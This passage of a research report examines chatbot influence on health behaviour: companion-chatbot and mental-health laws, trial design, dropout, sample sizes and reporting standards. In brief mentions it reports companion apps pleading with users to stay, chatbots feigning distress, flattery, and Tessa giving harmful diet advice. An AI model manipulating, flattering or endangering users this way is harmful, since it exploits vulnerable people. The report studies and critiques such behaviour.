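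This threshold excludes most of the influence measured so far. Companion apps use manipulative techniques when they send messages pleading with users to stay, but an extra minute of conversation is not significant harm. The ban could apply if a company's pleading messages kept a lonely teenager online for most of the night, month after month, and the teenager became ill. A bank whose chatbot frightened customers into ruinous investments would be a clearer case. Someone steered to a slightly worse fund or a sponsored book would probably have no claim under this article, and a court would struggle to find significant harm in a change of a few points on an attachment scale or in a user's failure to apologise to someone.

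By contrast, Tessa's diet advice could do significant harm to a person with an eating disorder, but the chatbot gave it openly, in answer to questions. A regulator would have to argue that the chatbot had exploited the user's illness to distort their behaviour, which is hard to do if it only gave wrong advice.

American states have mostly regulated particular kinds of chatbot. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires companions to tell users that they are not talking to a person, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California requires such a notice where users might otherwise be misled. Every three hours, companies there must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. California's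 law also lets people sue if a violation injures them.

These laws could help in the most serious cases, when a user is in danger, but they would do less about the influence described above. Kirk's participants became attached to something they knew was an AI, and an AI label did not protect Cheng's participants from flattery. As passed, neither law bans a chatbot from pleading with an adult who wants to leave. A bill introduced in Washington State in 2026 does target chatbots that feign distress or loneliness when a minor tries to end a conversation.

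The definition of a companion also matters. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, a third of British adults had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used an app made for companionship. California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It may therefore include some general-purpose chatbots, but it exempts those used only for customer service.

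Illinois and Utah passed laws on mental health chatbots in 2025. Illinois bars companies from offering therapy by AI and allows licensed therapists to use AI only in a supporting role. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so Tessa, which NEDA promoted as a prevention resource, might have escaped the ban. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires companies to disclose that they are AI, and restricts advertising and the sale of users' health data. These rules would not have kept diet tips out of Tessa's answers. Utah also gives companies a defence against some legal claims if they have documented how they test their chatbot and involve licensed professionals in developing it. That would have given Cass a reason to have eating-disorder specialists check the new feature before patients used it.

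## Why has so little of this influence been measured well?

Utah's law gives companies a reason to test their mental health chatbots, but published research offers few good examples of how to do so. Researchers often assign people at random to a chatbot or a comparison, but they seldom check on those people months later, and they rarely change one feature of a chatbot while keeping the rest the same. Cost is part of the reason, because the effect of a single feature is probably so small that a trial needs thousands of people to detect it.

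### What the reviews counted

Four reviews of health chatbots show how researchers work. Fu and colleagues covered healthy habits, and Zhang and colleagues covered mental health. *Conversational Agents in Health Care* (2022) covered 47 experiments with chatbots meant to change behaviour. *Conversational Agents Supporting Self-Management in People With a Chronic Disease* (Peerbolte, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) covered 24 studies of illnesses such as diabetes and cancer. Some studies may appear in more than one review.

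| What researchers did | Healthy habits | Behaviour change | Chronic disease | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned people at random | 14 of 43 studies | 26 of 47 | 11 of 24 | 15 of 26 |
| Named a theory behind the chatbot | 28 of 43 | 12 of 47 | Not counted | 12 of 26 |
| Checked on people after the programme | 5 of 33 | Not counted | Not counted | 7 of 44 results |

Between a third and just over half of the studies were randomised, and fewer included follow-up. Of the 33 studies of healthy habits that measured outcomes, only four took place in real-world settings, and none of those four was randomised.

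A theory helps because it specifies what a chatbot should change first, such as a user's confidence, so researchers can check whether the chatbot changed it. Counts of theories depend on how reviewers define a theory. Fu and colleagues counted CBT, a treatment, as a theory, which probably explains much of their higher figure. The 2022 review also found that studies with the same theory used different techniques, so knowing the theory isn't enough to identify the techniques a chatbot used.

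There is even less research on single features, such as proactivity. Chaves and Gerosa found 18 papers that reported something about proactivity, but only seven had set out to study it, and most of the others reported it as an incidental finding. The papers in that part of their survey relied mainly on chat logs, interviews and questionnaires, which can show that an interruption annoyed people but not whether they later did what the chatbot suggested.

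Fu and colleagues describe one study that did isolate the effect of a single feature, personalised examples. The examples raised people's motivation to exercise by about one standard deviation but lowered their confidence that they could do it by more than two and a half. Those two answers are not enough to predict whether people would exercise more.

### Chatbots that come with other help

The 2022 review also counted behaviour change techniques, such as setting a goal or explaining how to do an exercise. Chatbot programmes used an average of nine, and the comparison groups got an average of two. If the chatbot group does better, the cause could be any of the extra techniques or the conversation itself.

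Many chatbots also come with other kinds of help. Fifteen of the 23 chatbots that Peerbolte and colleagues examined were part of a wider programme. One cancer programme added a pedometer, exercise bands and weekly phone calls from staff. Only one of the 24 studies in their review stated explicitly which techniques it used and how the chatbot delivered them. Reviewers can also lose track of which studies included human support. Zhang and colleagues write that 18 of their 26 studies did, but their own table marks only seven.

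Pooling trials does not solve this problem. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* points out that meta-analyses usually judge each chatbot as a single "technology package", which makes it hard to tell which parts work. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to examine individual features in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*. Two reviewers read the descriptions of chatbots in 11 randomised trials and scored six features from 1 to 5.

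In trials of chatbots with high scores for emotional responsiveness, the odds of completing the programme were about three times as high with the chatbot as in the control group. In the other trials the odds were about equal. Warmth may not explain this difference, because nobody had assigned it at random. The chatbots' features also tended to occur together, and no statistical method can separate the effects of two features that always do. One trial, for example, scored high on both emotional responsiveness and feedback. The completion results for deep dialogue and for encouraging users to open up were almost identical, presumably because much the same trials scored high on both.

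### Questionnaires and dropout

Questionnaires are cheap and often the only way to measure moods and opinions, but problems arise when reviewers combine their results with other outcomes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven eligible studies, whose outcomes included changes of attitude, intentions, compliance with a request, and people's ratings of how persuasive a message was. It used intentions and compliance where available, because such ratings may exaggerate a message's effect. The petition experiments suggest that even a real change of attitude is a poor predictor of action.

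Participants also have to stay long enough to fill in the last questionnaire. Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, pooled 41 randomised trials. About 18% of chatbot users dropped out of trials lasting up to eight weeks, and 27% dropped out of longer ones. In the longer trials, the odds of leaving were about a third higher with a chatbot than in the control group. Dropout from the chatbot group was higher when the control group was a waiting list, as it was in 18 of the trials.

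Uneven dropout can make a chatbot appear to help when it does not. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* describes a trial of 285 people in which significantly more chatbot users than controls had left by the one-month follow-up. Those who left had started with an average anxiety score of 11.2, compared with 7.3 for those who stayed.

Suppose 20 out of 100 chatbot users start with an anxiety score of 11 and the other 80 with a score of 7, an average of 7.8. If the 20 leave and nobody's anxiety changes, the average falls to 7.0. Researchers can avoid mistaking this fall for an improvement by comparing people with their own starting scores, but they still have to guess how those who left would have fared.

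### Novelty, new models and private data

A new chatbot may hold people's attention just because it is new, and in Kirk's experiment much of the early appeal of warmth faded within a month. Yet the most common length of use in Fu's review was a single session (10 of 43 studies). Rajan (2026), in *AI conversational agents as population health infrastructure*, notes that almost no study reports effects beyond a few months, so early gains could be a novelty effect.

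The software changes too. *Comparing Five Generative AI Chatbots’ Answers to LLM-Generated Clinical Questions* began in October 2024 with three chatbots and added DeepSeek and Grok-3 when they appeared a few months later. This was easy because the study only compared answers to questions. In a six-month trial, people who joined before a model change would receive a different treatment from those who joined after it. Researchers may not know when the model changes, since Microsoft Copilot, one of the original three chatbots, did not specify which model it was using.

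Researchers can avoid this by running an openly available model, such as the Llama model in Kirk's experiment, on their own computers. The model then stays the same throughout the study, but by the time the results appear, the public may be using a much more capable one.

Companies can measure influence best, because they can see how millions of people use a product and can give a random half of them a different version. But they don't have to publish what they learn. Even Fang and colleagues, who had a shopping platform's sales data, could not read its chatbot's conversations. Outsiders who build their own chatbot can see everything users do with it, but they have to recruit each user and often pay them.

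### The price of isolating one feature

The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the effect. For two equal groups, the approximation applied earlier to Laura's trial is:

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ SMD² ≈ 15.7 ÷ SMD²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which limits false alarms to one in 20 when there is no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size. Because the formula squares the SMD, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

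| Effect to detect (SMD) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.11 | About 1,300 |
| 0.055 | About 5,200 |

The third row shows the average effect that Feng and colleagues found on young people's health behaviour, which is the effect of having a chatbot at all. A trial of sympathy would compare a sympathetic chatbot with one that is identical except for the sympathy, and the difference is likely to be smaller. If sympathy accounts for half of the benefit, the trial needs 5,200 people per group, as shown in the last row. If 22% drop out, as in the average chatbot group in Jabir's review, it has to start with about 6,700 per group.

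People who never use the chatbot raise the number further. In the trial reported in *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*, only 38% of the 858 teenagers in the chatbot group ever opened it. If a chatbot has an effect of 0.2 on those who open it and none on the others, the average effect is:

0.38 × 0.2 ≈ 0.076

A trial would then need about 2,700 people per group instead of 392. Analysing only those who opened the chatbot could bias the result, because they may have been keener from the start.

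A trial of 10,400 participants is huge for a university team but small for a large company. Fang's platform randomised more than four times as many customers in two months.

### Crossing initiative with emotional response

A two-by-two trial tests two features at once by giving people neither, one, the other or both. Suppose researchers build four versions of an exercise chatbot that give the same advice. Two versions only answer when the user writes, and two also send a reminder every afternoon. Within each pair, one replies neutrally when a user reports a bad day and the other replies with sympathy. Users' phones record how long they walk. The table gives invented averages of walking time, in minutes per week.

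| | Neutral replies | Sympathetic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 100 | 102 |
| Also sends reminders | 106 | 114 |

Reminders add 6 minutes when replies are neutral and 12 when they are sympathetic, an average of 9. Sympathetic replies add 2 minutes without reminders and 8 with them, an average of 5. The effect of reminders is 6 minutes larger when replies are sympathetic, a difference called an interaction. It might arise because reminders often arrive on bad days, and a user who writes back to say so is more likely to go out after a kind reply.

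A trial that compared only the plainest and fullest versions would find a difference of 14 minutes but could not show how much each feature contributed. If a company tested sympathy only on a chatbot that never messages users first, it would find a gain of 2 minutes and might drop the feature, even though sympathy adds 8 minutes when combined with reminders.

The design is efficient because every participant counts in both comparisons. With a standard deviation of 50 minutes, the average effect of reminders is an SMD of 0.18, which requires about 970 people in total to detect. The average effect of sympathy is an SMD of 0.10, which requires about 3,100 people, and the same people can be used to test reminders. The interaction is much harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences, each estimated from only half of the participants. Detecting an interaction of 6 minutes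 would require about 8,700 people.

*Impact of Conversational and Animation Features of a Mental Health App* (Six, Schlesener and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind. For two weeks, 209 students used one of four versions of an app in which a virtual coach taught CBT techniques. The versions differed in whether students could talk with the coach or only listen, and in whether the coach was animated or still.

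Depression scores fell slightly overall, from 6.4 to 5.5 on a 24-point scale, but neither conversation nor animation made a detectable difference. Everyone had the app, so the trial cannot show whether it caused the fall. With about 105 people on each side of a comparison, the formula gives 80% power only for effects of about 0.39 or more. Adjusting for students' starting scores would increase the power somewhat. The researchers also excluded students who completed fewer than two lessons or did not return the final survey.

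Animation reportedly improved students' experience of the app, but the published statistic for perceived usefulness implies a difference of about eight standard deviations, which is hardly believable.

Such experiments also give designers a cheap way to narrow down features before running a full trial. In *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*, researchers showed Black women animated images of a breast-screening chatbot that presented itself as, for example, a family doctor or a breast cancer survivor. They measured trust and intention to use the chatbot, but nobody in the experiment used it or booked a screening because of it.

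### Randomising every message

A micro-randomised trial makes better use of each participant by randomising many times. Only one of the 47 studies in the 2022 review was of this kind. Suppose 100 people install an exercise chatbot that randomly sends or withholds a reminder at four o'clock every day for 60 days, giving 6,000 random choices. If people walk an average of 450 steps in the hour after a reminder and 400 in the same hour on days without one, the reminder adds an average of 50 steps.

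The researchers can then see how the effect changes. If the effect falls from 90 steps in the first few days to 10 in the last few, the novelty has worn off. They can also compare weekdays with weekends, or rainy days with dry ones, to learn when a reminder is worth sending. The 6,000 choices provide less information than 6,000 separate people would, because one person's days resemble each other.

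This design suits reminders, whose effect should appear within hours, but it is a poor way to test warmth. A chatbot that was affectionate on Monday, cold on Tuesday and affectionate again on Wednesday would seem odd, and Monday's warmth might still influence the user on Tuesday. To test features that build a relationship, researchers need to keep each person on the same version for weeks. The daily design also cannot show whether reminders make people fitter after a year, because everyone gets about the same number of them.

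### Outcomes that need no reply

Researchers can sometimes use records that accumulate without the participant's help, such as pharmacy refills, university enrolments or steps counted by a phone. Refill and enrolment records also include people who have stopped answering messages. Georgia State, for example, could see whether students had registered even if they never texted the chatbot back. Phone records are less complete because people can drop out, as many did in the Lausanne exercise trial.

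Records also make long follow-up cheaper, and studies without it can overstate a programme's lasting benefit. Fu and colleagues describe a four-week programme to reduce eating disorder symptoms. Its advantage over the control group was 0.41 standard deviations at 12 weeks but 0.20 at 24 weeks, when it was no longer clearly different from zero.

### Reporting standards

Better reporting would make existing trials more useful. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on the quality of such studies fragmented. *A structured framework for effective and responsible generative artificial intelligence* points researchers to CONSORT, a reporting standard for randomised trials that covers details such as how researchers assigned people to groups and how many dropped out. The CONSORT-EHEALTH extension adapts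 it to trials of websites and apps.

Neither standard was designed for language models. Sallam, Barakat and Sallam (2024) proposed a checklist for research on generative AI in health care, in *A Preliminary Checklist (METRICS) to Standardize the Design and Reporting of Studies*, because no agreed guidelines existed. A later standard, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), applies to studies of chatbots that give health advice. According to *From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items*, it says researchers should state exactly which model they used, what they asked it, how they judged its performance and how humans supervised it.

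A study can follow CHART without measuring influence. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* followed it when testing five chatbots on 60 questions about diabetic nerve pain. Experts rated the answers for safety and accuracy, but no patient read them. A trial of influence needs to describe its participants as CONSORT requires and its software as CHART requires. It should also report the chatbot's full instructions, the rules for when it messages users first, any help from staff, and how much people used it. Rajan wants funders to require reports of how long effects last, which would fill a gap that no checklist for describing software can.

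### Is it enough that the whole package works?

People who run services may see little need to test the parts of a chatbot programme separately. A clinic that wants to help smokers needs to know whether more of them quit with the chatbot than with its usual counselling. It does not need to know whether the reminders or the kind words helped them quit, because patients will always receive both. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. On this view, researchers should spend their money on one large trial of the complete programme instead of on testing four versions of it.

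This argument is right for a fixed product in a similar setting. The Spanish smoking trial and the Georgia State trials are useful even though they don't show which feature mattered. Testing a whole programme is also more practical, because the whole usually has a larger effect than any of its parts and so needs a smaller trial.

Unlike aspirin, chatbots change from year to year. The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa, for example, gained a feature that wasn't in the version researchers tested. Knowing which parts of a chatbot produce the benefit would help a service decide which changes call for a new trial.

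Services also adapt programmes to save money. If the doctor on call produced most of the benefit in the Pakistani blood-pressure trial, a clinic that buys only the chatbot will get little of that benefit. A feature can introduce risks, as warmth did in Kirk's experiment, so a designer needs to know whether it helps before including it.

Researchers could first test the whole programme against a good alternative, with recorded outcomes and a long follow-up. If it works, they could then vary the parts that are expensive, risky or likely to change. They do not need to isolate the effects of minor details such as button colour.
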